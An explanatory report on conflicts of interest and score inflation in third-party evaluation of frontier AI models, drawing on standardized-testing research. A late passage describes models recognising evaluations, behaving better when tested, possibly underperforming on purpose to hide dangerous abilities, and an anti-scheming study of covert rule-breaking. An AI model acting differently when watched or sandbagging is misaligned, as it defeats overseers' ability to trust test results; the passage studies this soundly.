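# Incentive problems in the commercial market for third-party AI evaluation

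## Who tests frontier AI models and who pays for it

In third-party AI evaluation, organisations other than the developer test an AI model or examine the safety practices around it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a handful of other developers build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Third-party evaluators include charities, businesses and government institutes. Some produce rankings that customers consult before choosing a model. Others look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, often before a model goes on sale.

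Demand for third-party evaluation is growing, partly because lawmakers have begun to ask for it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it appears in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and in an Illinois statute, SB 315. Supply is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists a few specialised private evaluators and a few government agencies, and only a few developers take part, all voluntarily.

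Many evaluators also rely on the developers they test for fees, free computing, early access to models or the prospect of more work. Each of these can create a conflict of interest, meaning a stake or tie that gives an evaluator a reason to favour one finding over another. An evaluator is independent if it is free from such influence and a reasonable outsider would judge it to be so.

### From test items to a decision

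Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a new model can break into computer systems. The evaluator cannot test it on every system, so they write forty exercises. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, describes a common format in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In a "capture the flag" challenge, the model gets a set of tools and must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer. Finding the flag counts as success, so a program can mark the exercise.

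Each exercise is an item, a single question or task in a test. The domain is the whole range of ability or behaviour that the test samples and that its score should describe, in this case general skill at breaking into computers. A benchmark is a fixed set of items used to test many models under the same scoring rule.

If the model solves thirty of the forty exercises, its score of 75 per cent strictly measures only its performance on those exercises. Readers take the score as a measure of its ability across the domain, and somebody then acts on it. The developer may add safeguards or postpone the release, or a ministry may warn hospitals. At the Institute, a worrying result on quick automated tests leads to one to two weeks of manual work. If that also produces a worrying result, several weeks of expert probing and trials with human subjects can follow.

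A score on forty exercises can misrepresent a model's ability across the whole domain by chance. If the exercises were a random draw from the domain, the standard error of the score would be √(0.75 × 0.25 / 40), or about 7 percentage points, and a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 62 to 88 per cent. Adding exercises narrows that interval but doesn't correct an unbalanced sample. The Institute found that models' performance can vary greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the rest. Adding exercises also doesn't help if the developer has trained the model on very similar ones, because that training raises the score more than the ability.

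Psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities and traits, has long had words for these faults. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to apply the discipline to AI, explains that a test is reliable if its results stay consistent across occasions and markers, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A benchmark can therefore be very reliable without being valid.

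### Rankings, private tests and safety assessments

Evaluators sell or give away three services, and the person who relies on the result does not always pay for it.

Public rankings help customers choose between models. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, runs a set of tests on each major model and combines the scores into a single index. Its founders told the podcast Latent Space, in *Artificial Analysis* (2026), that they could not copy developers' own figures because every developer prompts its model differently. They recalled that Google had built 32 worked examples for every topic of a well-known knowledge test so that Gemini 1.0 Ultra would beat GPT-4. Artificial Analysis repeats its tests until the index has a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus one point. Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by the votes of users who compare two answers without knowing which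 models wrote them.

Developers use private testing to learn how their own models perform, and they decide who else sees the results. Artificial Analysis and Arena also offer this service. Arena has run more than 300 tests of models before their release, according to *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, by the investor-research site Sacra. Arena's paid tests use the same voting system as its public leaderboard. The data company Scale AI announced a similar service, tied to the American government's AI safety institute, in *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI*. Developers could take the tests and then choose whether to share the results with the institute.

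Safety assessments examine a developer's claims about danger, for instance that a model would give a novice little help in making a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes their purpose as confirming evaluations or claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. This is narrower than an open search for problems because it starts from the developer's claims. In practice the work varies. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes tests that outsiders design and run, reviews of OpenAI's own methods, and sessions in which specialists try a model on problems from their field. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the worst harm a malicious user could do with them, and changed the procedure after their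 comments.

METR and Apollo Research are the best-known private third-party evaluators. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Until recently, both worked mostly from outside the developers, but the field is starting to try embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the developer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six people from Apollo would spend four months at OpenAI.

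None of these assessments certifies that a model is safe. The AI Security Institute wrote in its early account that the science was too young for that, and in September 2026 the science journalist Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. The public and its regulators rely on these assessments the most, but they rarely pay for them except through the government institutes.

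### Where the money comes from

Most evaluators have several kinds of income, so the same names appear more than once in the map below. Two of them have not been mentioned yet: Epoch AI, a nonprofit that researches trends in AI and builds benchmarks, and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave.

| Source of income | Examples in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fees from developers | Apollo Research (evaluations), Artificial Analysis (private benchmarking), Epoch AI (building benchmarks and testing models) |
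| Donations | METR, Transluce, Epoch AI |
| Government budgets | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Subscriptions and products | Artificial Analysis (data and reports), Apollo Research (software that monitors AI agents) |
| Investors | Apollo Research, Artificial Analysis, Arena |

In a developer-pays arrangement, the tested company both chooses and pays its evaluator. Apollo Research defends a version of this in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), arguing that evaluators deserve fair pay for their work. It generally asks clients for the market rate, refuses any fee that depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The published norms do not mention free computing credits.

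Apollo Research no longer relies only on fees for commercial income. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It had raised a first round of investment led by the fund 50Y, though philanthropy would still pay for some of its research and governance work. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes both the company's evaluation work and Watcher, a tool it offers for supervising coding agents.

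METR, by contrast, is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It does use "significant free tokens" from them. Tokens are the fragments of text by which developers meter and price the use of their models, so free tokens are in effect free computing. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, named this free access as one of its conflicting incentives. At the time, METR was also open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, but it now refuses donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction. It still uses free tokens and gives no figure for them. If a developer withdrew them, METR would need to raise more money to replace them.

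Artificial Analysis charges developers for private benchmarking but does not accept payment for its rankings. Its policy in *Access the world's leading insights on AI* is that "Providers cannot pay for results, methodology changes, or listing on the website." Its other business is subscriptions, which cost $417 a month for a single seat billed yearly and a negotiated price for large organisations. Artificial Analysis lists the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the computer scientist Andrew Ng among its backers.

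When the Latent Space host asked whether Artificial Analysis got computing discounts from developers or paid for its own computing, the answer in the transcript was "a mix". Developers also give the company private connections to models for testing. Because a developer could put a better model behind such a connection than the one its customers get, Artificial Analysis opens accounts under other names and repeats the tests as an anonymous customer. It tells developers about this practice, and the founders say none has objected, since each wants to be sure that its competitors cannot cheat.

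The AI Security Institute is publicly funded, but it needs developers to give it access to their models before release. It is unclear whether they also let it use those models for free. OpenAI says in a post that it offers all of its third-party assessors payment, free credits or both, and that some decline. The post lists OpenAI's work with the British and American institutes separately, so the offer may not cover them. METR lists the Institute among its donors.

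An evaluator that refuses money from AI companies can still receive donations from their employees. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce discloses that employees of Anthropic supplied 32 per cent of its revenue in 2025 and employees of OpenAI another 6 per cent, all as gifts without conditions. It took nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026. However, OpenAI covers computing, devices and desks for Transluce's unpaid six-week assessment inside the company, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

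*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Bak-Coleman traces a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up and support evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would feel about an oil inspector with similar ties to BP and Shell. His charts document relationships, and he does not point to a finding that any of them changed. But he applies METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew of the ties would trust the assessment materially less. An evaluator can fail that test without ever having slanted a result.

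### How much testing is external

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examined 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results. For every evaluation cited in a card, the study identified which organisation carried it out and who funded that organisation. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68 per cent were internal, meaning that the developer tested its own model. The other 166 or so involved an outside evaluator, an average of a little more than two per card.

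Developers often use the same few outside evaluators, and they fund some of the evaluators that help them. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports the outside evaluators. One study found that this funding is significantly more concentrated than it would be if it were allocated by chance.

Epoch AI's funding is an example of such concentration within one organisation. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has given about $47.8 million since June 2022, or about 95 per cent of all donations with a stated amount. This includes $22.7 million given in October 2026. Epoch also works under contract for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, among others, and aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants would.

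The ICML count is preliminary, as its authors say, and covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. It also leaves out any outside test that developers do not cite in their system cards, which would exclude private tests and many independent studies. How much this omission matters depends on the subject. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a separate mapping, searched more widely for work on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. It analysed 248 third-party sources and 186 reports from developers, whose own coverage was often superficial. The ICML count also gives a quick set of automated questions the same weight as a month of expert testing. The 68 per cent is therefore a fair measure of what developers choose to cite, but a poor measure of how much scrutiny their models get. Concentrated funding means that a change of mind at one foundation could weaken several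 evaluators at once, though it does not prove that funders influence results.

### The comparison with standardized testing

Scale AI has compared its evaluation service to college readiness tests. Schools, universities and licensing boards have relied on standardized tests for decades. Like the hacking exercises, these tests use a few dozen items to represent a large domain, and someone makes a decision based on the score. Commercial publishers write many of them for clients who want the scores to be good. Researchers have had a long time to study what happens when teachers prepare pupils for particular questions or when questions leak, but AI evaluation has no comparable record yet.

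The comparison with school testing may fail in three ways. One is that the developer, who is the client, also builds the model being tested. A school district can change what it teaches, but it has to take the pupils who live there. A developer decides what its model learns from, can train several versions and submit the best, and can retrain after a disappointing score. This should make preparing for a particular test far more effective than any cramming course. The same control also lets an honest developer find test questions in the training material and remove them before training begins, which no teacher can do.

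If test items get into a model's training data, which is called contamination, every copy of the model has seen them and no unaffected copies are left for comparison. When one pupil sees a stolen exam paper, most of the other pupils' scores still mean something. Identical copies also help the evaluator, who can run the same model through a test hundreds of times, or give old items to one copy and new items to another, knowing that any difference in the results does not come from a difference between the examinees.

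Finally, evaluators have very few clients. A publisher of school tests can lose one district and still have many others. METR names five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, Transluce's policy names seven frontier developers, and Apollo Research reports that in 2025 it ran evaluations for "all major labs". If an evaluator earned equal fees from seven developers and offended one, it would lose a seventh of its income and its access to one of the most important sets of models. This should make evaluators more cautious than test publishers. The rivalry that Artificial Analysis describes works against this caution, because each developer has its own reasons to want evaluators to be strict with the others.

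## Teaching to the test and score inflation

Score inflation is a rise in test scores that is larger than the rise in ability across the whole subject the test samples. In *Measuring Up* (2008), Koretz, a professor of education at Harvard, gives the example of a magazine publisher who wants to hire interns with large vocabularies. Each applicant knows far more words than a test could include, so the publisher tests 40 words of medium difficulty, and the scores rank the applicants fairly well. If someone teaches every applicant those 40 words on the way to the test, most of them score high, and an applicant who paid attention to the lesson can beat one with a larger vocabulary.

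The 40 words were fine, so the publisher could not have found the problem by inspecting the test. It would have needed to know how the applicants had prepared, or to test them again on other words.

The psychologist Donald Campbell described the general problem in the 1970s. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors taught struggling pupils and earned more if the pupils' test scores rose. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal. He also thought that achievement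 tests could work well as long as teachers aimed at general competence.

### Which preparation inflates a score

"Teaching to the test" can mean anything from sound teaching to fraud. Mehrens and Kaminski arranged these practices along a continuum in *Methods for Improving Standardized Test Scores* (1989). At one end, a teacher covers the subject without looking at what the test contains. Further along, the teacher chooses objectives that match the test, and then adds practice in the test's question format. At the far end, pupils practise on the test itself or on a parallel form, a second version with different questions. Mehrens and Kaminski accepted general instruction and rejected the far end. They argued that the acceptable limit between the two depends on how broad a conclusion people want to draw from the score. For example, a teacher who only wants to know whether the class has learned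 this week's word list can teach exactly those words.

Koretz sorts test preparation by its effect on scores. Better teaching methods, more teaching time and harder work produce real gains, at least up to a point. Reallocation shifts time and effort towards the material on the test. It is useful if pupils were weak in that material, but it inflates scores if the teacher neglects other important parts of the domain. Coaching focuses on small details of the test, such as question format. Cheating includes changing pupils' answer sheets.

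Reallocation still teaches pupils the tested material, but coaching may not. Applicants who learn the publisher's 40 words do know those words, whereas a pupil who learns to eliminate wrong answers in a multiple-choice test may not be able to solve the equations on it. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, give an example from geometry. Because pupils can't work out square roots by hand, question writers usually choose right-angled triangles whose sides are whole numbers. Some teachers therefore tell pupils to memorise the most common sets, such as 3, 4 and 5. The pupils then get the answer right without learning Pythagoras's theorem.

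Koretz (2005) argued in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that matching a test closely to the official curriculum is not enough to prevent score inflation, because even a well-aligned test is a limited sample of the domain. His "acid test" for any preparation is whether the gains carry over to other measures of the domain and to life outside school. By that standard, even a teacher with good intentions can inflate scores if the gains don't carry over.

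### The evidence from schools

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor urban school district. They reported scores as grade equivalents, in which 3.7 was the national median for a third-grader in spring. In 1986, the last year of the district's old test, the median school scored 4.25 in mathematics. The district then switched to another commercial multiple-choice test, and the median fell to 3.7. By 1990 it was back up to 4.3, and the district appeared to have recovered.

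That year the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months of schooling below the 1986 result on the same test. After they adjusted for newer national norms, the median was 3.7, six months below the score the district was publishing. Five schools scored at least a year lower on the old test than on the current one.

To check whether pupils had not tried because the test didn't count, the researchers gave some of them a parallel form of the current test, and the scores differed from the official ones by no more than a month. The mix of pupils had also changed too little to explain the drop. The researchers then wrote their own test with the same content as the current one but different kinds of question, and used pupils in other districts to put the two on the same scale. Pupils scored seven months lower on the researchers' test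 in mathematics and three months lower in reading. The reading results were less consistent, since the median school did about as well on the old test as on the current one in 1990.

The result from the parallel form also matters for AI evaluation. The form had new questions but revealed no score inflation, although tests of other designs did. It seems that the pupils had become good at that kind of test, rather than just memorising particular questions.

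Kentucky built its own test in the 1990s and held schools accountable for the results. In Education Week (2008), Koretz counted Kentucky among the most serious cases of score inflation in the research literature. A review by Hambleton and colleagues (1995) found that the state's fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation, which would lift an average pupil to roughly the 77th percentile of the earlier group. Scores had not risen on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no consequences for schools. Koretz and colleagues cite studies of several states in which gains on the state test were two to six times those on the national one.

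The national test is an audit test here, a second test of the same domain that nobody has prepared for. It can also mislead. Kentucky's national reading average rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, but the share of pupils left out because of disabilities or limited English rose from 3.9 to 8.9 per cent of the weighted sample, according to an analysis published by NCES, the federal education statistics office. Some of the gain may therefore have come from testing fewer weak readers.

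Cheating is easier to identify. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), searched the results of more than 35,000 Chicago classrooms for two signs: scores that jumped one year and fell back the next, and improbable answer patterns, such as many pupils giving the same block of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year. But when they simulated a teacher who corrected six answers for half the class, their method caught fewer than 60 per cent of cases.

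In 2002 the city let them retest over 100 classrooms under supervision, a few weeks after the official test. The table gives the average gain since the previous spring, in the test's own units.

| Classrooms | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Maths, official test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers only | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
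| Large gains only | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Random choice (subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The suspected cheaters lost more than half of their reading gain, while the classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept nearly all of theirs. A large gain alone is therefore not evidence of score inflation.

Phelps, a critic of this literature, calls it a fallacy that high stakes cause score inflation. He points to the physician John Cannell, who discovered in the 1980s that every American state using nationally normed tests reported above-average scores. Cannell blamed cheating and lax security, and Phelps says those tests carried no stakes. *Source of Lake Wobegon* adds that the 1991 study names neither its district nor its tests. This is a fair complaint because outsiders can't check how similar the tests were. But anonymity was a condition of access, and another district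 withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being recognised.

Chicago's results count against Phelps's view of stakes. From 1996 the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached national norms in reading. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in the others. Lax security may make cheating possible, but the new penalties gave teachers a reason to cheat.

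### Using one test to measure and to reward

Officials often want to use the same test to measure how much pupils know and to reward or punish their teachers. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, argues that one test cannot do both well. To compare this year's pupils with last year's, test makers need to put both sets of scores on one scale. If every question is new, a higher average could mean better pupils or easier questions. So test makers try questions out in advance or repeat some, often 20 per cent or more, from the year before. They also keep formats uniform, since familiar kinds of questions produce predictable results.

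All of this helps teachers guess what will come up. A test with new questions in unfamiliar formats would be much harder to prepare for, but nobody could compare its results with last year's.

Neal therefore proposes two tests. A conventional one, with no consequences for teachers, would track what pupils know. A second, rewritten every year in varied formats, would be used only to judge teachers. It would rank pupils against others who had started the year at a similar level, which doesn't require a scale that stays fixed from year to year. Each pupil's rank might be less reliable than a conventional score, but a teacher's result averages over many pupils.

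One of Neal's examples is the American accountancy exam. Between 2005 and 2010, the pass rate on its regulation section rose from just over 40 per cent to over 50 per cent, while content and format stayed roughly the same. In 2011 the exam's computer format changed but the section's content did not, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth. It partly recovered the next year. The accountancy institute maintained that the passing standard had never changed. Neal infers that preparation companies had learned the old format and needed time to learn the new one. Other causes are possible, but accounting courses are unlikely to have got worse that quickly.

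The main rival proposal, from Hanushek, is to build a bank of questions so large and varied that the only way to prepare for a random draw from it would be to learn the subject. Neal replies that this depends on how the bank is built. If the writers follow strict specifications and pre-test each question, coaches will work out the specifications, but if they don't, the scores lose their common scale. This weakens the proposal but doesn't quite defeat it, because coaching has to become more expensive as the bank grows more varied, and at some point it may cost more than teaching the subject. Neal doesn't estimate where that point is.

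Neal's dilemma is milder for AI models in one respect. An evaluator can replace every question and still compare an old model with a new one by running both on the fresh set, provided that the developer still offers the old model. Schools can't do this with last year's fifth-graders, who have changed since they took the test. However, the ranking that Neal recommends is less useful for AI models. It may be enough for a customer choosing between models, but a ministry deciding whether to warn hospitals needs to know what a model can do, because even the lowest-ranked model could be dangerous.

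More precise tests can also encourage test preparation. Riehl and Welch (2022), in *Accountability, test prep incentives, and the design of math and English exams*, examined exams in six states and found that mathematics tests usually measured pupils near the pass mark more precisely than English tests did. Extra teaching was therefore more likely to help such a pupil pass in mathematics than in English. By their preferred measure, the incentive to prepare pupils was 22 per cent stronger in mathematics, which may partly explain why studies of school accountability find larger effects on mathematics scores. Riehl and Welch take no position on whether the additional learning is useful outside the exam. A precise AI ranking probably has a similar effect, because a developer can expect even a small improvement to show when an index is accurate to within a point, as Artificial Analysis intends.

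### Training on the test task

A developer can inflate a benchmark score without seeing any of the benchmark's questions. Suppose a benchmark consists of four-option questions about law and medicine, and the developer adds several hundred thousand other four-option exam questions to the training data. The model gets better at choosing between four options, which corresponds to coaching, and learns more of the facts that exams often test, which corresponds to reallocation. Its score rises, though it may be no better at reading a contract.

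Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt named this practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They distinguish it from training on leaked questions and do not regard it as misconduct. To correct for it, they give every model the same further training on relevant practice tasks before comparing scores. They applied this method to openly available models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Newer models had scored higher than older ones trained with similar amounts of computing, but that advantage largely disappeared after the extra training.

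The remedy is like giving every test-taker the same cramming course. Neal makes a similar point about the entrance exam for American graduate schools, arguing that it can still rank applicants correctly after everyone has learned the tricks, if able applicants learn them at least as easily as others. But evaluators learn little from the method about how good a model is in absolute terms. They also need to be able to train the model further, which for a closed model requires the developer's cooperation.

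### Audit tests for models

The best-known early audit test for language models is GSM1k, introduced in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write more than a thousand new problems to match GSM8K in difficulty, number of steps and size of answer. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 percentage points, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. School arithmetic no longer distinguishes leading models, so the study now matters mainly for its method.

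GSM1k resembles the parallel form in the 1991 school study. It has new questions of the same kind, so it can detect memorised questions. But a model that has practised thousands of similar problems will do well on both the original and the new questions, so the absence of a gap doesn't rule out score inflation from training on the test task. To detect that, evaluators need a test that covers the same domain in a different way.

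Later audit tests often use material that did not exist when the developer trained the model. In *MathArena* (2025), Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues ran models on new mathematics competitions soon after the problems appeared. They found strong signs that models had been trained on problems from the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school competition, so the scores on that edition were inflated. But the best models also did well on harder contests held in 2025, which shows that much of their ability was real.

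For programming, *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a regularly updated set of real software problems. The same agent and model solved about 43 per cent of an established benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and about 19 per cent of the new set. This gap does not measure inflation, because the new problems came from many more software projects and may have been harder. Neal warns that the school studies have the same weakness, because two tests of a subject never have identical content, so a gap between them is not definitive proof of inflation.

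An evaluator can reduce this uncertainty with a model that could not have prepared for either test, such as one trained before the benchmark existed. Suppose that this older model scores 30 per cent on the benchmark and 30 per cent on the audit test, which suggests that the two are about equally hard. If a new model then scores 80 and 60, its gain is 50 points on the benchmark and 30 on the audit test. The difference, 20 points, is an estimate of the inflation:

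inflation ≈ (gain on the benchmark) − (gain on the audit test)

This works only if a point means about the same on both tests. Near the top of the scale it usually doesn't, because a model that already scores 95 per cent has little room to gain.

Evaluators can also place audit items inside the main test. Koretz and colleagues tried this in New York's mathematics exams, where scores in one grade had risen nearly seven times as much as on the national test. To catch pupils who had memorised whole-number triangles, for instance, they suggest a triangle problem that requires a calculator and has no whole-number answer. In many of the trials, pupils who had just missed the pass mark the year before, and so were likely to get the most test preparation, did relatively worse on the audit items, as expected. Other trials found no such effect, though most had few audit items and little statistical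 power. This problem is smaller for AI models because an evaluator can use hundreds of audit items.

### Practice tasks, broad training and models that recognise tests

Suppose a developer buys ten thousand practice tasks in the format of a coding benchmark, and its model's score rises from 50 to 70 per cent. An audit test that uses other programming languages and a different marking method can help show whether the new score is inflated. If the model's audit score also rises by 20 points, the practice tasks improved its programming. If the audit score rises by only 5 points, about 15 points of the benchmark gain are inflation. A test with new tasks in the original format would probably not detect that inflation.

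Another developer trains its model on a much wider range of material, and the model improves everywhere. Its scores are not inflated, even if they rise steeply and the developer wanted them to. But it is hard to establish that a model has improved everywhere, because developers follow their progress on dozens of public benchmarks and can prepare for all of them. A rise across those benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Better evidence would come from tests that the developer did not choose and from the model's performance in ordinary work.

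A model that recognises a test and behaves differently is harder to classify. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to tell test transcripts from real use across 1,000 samples. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Newer models are likely to be better at telling the difference, though doing so when asked doesn't show that a model behaves differently during tests.

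Recognising a test does not alone help a model solve a problem that is beyond it, though a model could deliberately do worse to hide a dangerous ability. Scores on tests of behaviour are easier to inflate, because a model that recognises a test can behave better than it usually does. If a model follows its rules in 99 per cent of tests and 90 per cent of ordinary use, the test score is 9 percentage points too high. Strictly, this is inflation only if the gap has grown. If an earlier version had the same gap, both scores are too high but the improvement between them is real. If the new version has only become better at spotting tests, its score rises while its behaviour in ordinary use stays the same.

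New questions won't reveal this, since the model may recognise them as a test too. An evaluator would have to compare test results with records of ordinary use, or change how strongly the model's reasoning treats the situation as a test and see whether its behaviour changes. OpenAI and Apollo Research used the second method in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against covert action before it acted. In tests, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen that suspicion, and more common when they weakened it. The researchers could not rule out that test recognition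 caused part of the improvement.

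## How test questions leak and what a leak does to scores

A test item leaks when it becomes available to people who will take the test or who prepare others for it. If a pupil photographs an exam paper and posts it online, every question on it has leaked, even if nobody reads the post. Contamination occurs when leaked items, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data or in something it can look up during the test. Even then, the model's score may not be inflated, because a leaked item only raises the score if the model would otherwise have got that item wrong.

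Scores can also become inflated without a leak, as they probably did in the 1991 school study. Practice questions can resemble real ones by coincidence. Wang, Prendergast and Lottridge (2025), in *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era*, had language models write two sets of questions for an American certification exam for family doctors. One set was based on public descriptions of a doctor's work, and the other on the exam board's confidential guidelines and sample items. By the study's software measures, the two sets were often highly similar on high blood pressure and viral pneumonia, but less alike on immunisation. The study did not test whether practising on such questions raises scores.

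*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) uses "contamination" more broadly, to include cases where a model has already been exposed to the document a question is based on, or to the outcome of an event it is asked to predict. In both cases the score can mislead even though the test question itself never leaked.

### Kaplan and the computerised GRE

In November 1993 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which makes the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test for American graduate schools, introduced an adaptive version. In an adaptive test, the computer gives harder questions after right answers and easier ones after wrong answers. The paper test was given only a few times a year, with new questions each time, but candidates could take the adaptive test on almost any day. Someone who took it on Monday could describe it to a friend who had booked for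 Friday.

ETS expected GRE candidates to see different questions, and in May 1994 it assured a committee of the New York State Senate that the test used many pools of questions at once. It actually used a single pool until the end of September 1994, then switched to a second. *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, a group critical of standardized testing, quotes ETS test developers who had warned a year before the launch that candidates might each memorise some questions and combine them.

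Motz's (1997) court opinion in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* gives the fullest account of what happened next. In August 1994 Kaplan, the world's largest test-preparation company, had four employees take the test to familiarize themselves with it. Three more took it that autumn, and the questions they remembered overlapped heavily. Kaplan then recruited another fifteen employees around the country and used their reports to compile a list of about 200 questions then in use. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), the company said this was 70 to 80 per cent of all the questions on the test, which would mean that the pool held fewer than 300.

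Kaplan sent the list to ETS in December. ETS suspended the test for a week, then offered it on fewer days for months and began to rotate its question pools. A spokesman told The Daily Pennsylvanian (1995) that the pools were too large for anyone to cheat by memorising them, but promised to add hundreds of questions.

ETS then sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. Motz found that neither side could win the copyright claim without a trial. He wrote that nobody could reasonably have blamed Kaplan if it had only told ETS about the problem, but Kaplan had also hired a public relations firm, written to the deans of more than 80 colleges and universities, and used the affair in its advertising. He wrote that a trial might show that Kaplan was behind in preparing courses for adaptive tests and wanted to delay the tests, but that one could also conclude it had acted fairly. *ETS Settles Lawsuit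 Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reported that Kaplan settled in January 1998 for $150,000 and agreed not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again.

Kaplan proved that the questions could leak, but not that anyone's score was inflated, and ETS said it had no evidence of that. However, ETS's president later conceded in a deposition that one or two good memorisers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage. ETS's staff had described this weakness before the launch, but the company acted only after Kaplan exposed it.

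### Reused SAT papers in Asia

The College Board, the nonprofit that owns the SAT, an admissions test for American undergraduate courses, often reused questions and whole sections abroad after they had appeared in the United States. Reuters investigated the practice in March 2016, and Coconuts' *Students who took SATs in Hong Kong had seen questions before* reprints its report. Test-preparation schools in Asia had people take the American test and photograph or memorise it, and collected questions that American pupils discussed online. One student, Xingyuan Ding, had a booklet of key words from past answers. He scored a perfect 800 on the reading section in Hong Kong in December 2013, and told Reuters that he had already known about half the answers when he took it.

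In an internal presentation from June 2013, College Board officials counted 18 versions of the SAT, called forms, in their inventory. Nine had leaked at least in part, and the College Board planned to use five of those nine outside the United States in the coming school year. It later confirmed that it had reused material from some of the leaked forms, but only in countries where it had not found that material circulating. Officials had warned in the 2013 presentation, however, that students travel abroad to take the test.

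Reusing test forms saved money and helped the College Board keep scores comparable. A new form took up to 30 months to develop and cost about $1 million. A spokesman said using every form only once might more than double the test fee. The fee was then up to $54.50, plus a $53 surcharge in East Asia.

The College Board also had a commercial reason not to cut test dates. It cut them in South Korea, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, but not in China, which supplied 29,000 of its 64,000 test-takers in East Asia. According to the presentation, fewer dates would help the rival ACT exam. In a letter to Reuters (College Board, 2016), the organisation said instead that it had kept the Chinese dates because it had no evidence that anyone had stolen papers there. Reuters estimated that cutting dates in China would have cost the College Board up to $1.5 million in a year, less than 0.2 per cent of its revenue,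 so money may not have been the deciding factor.

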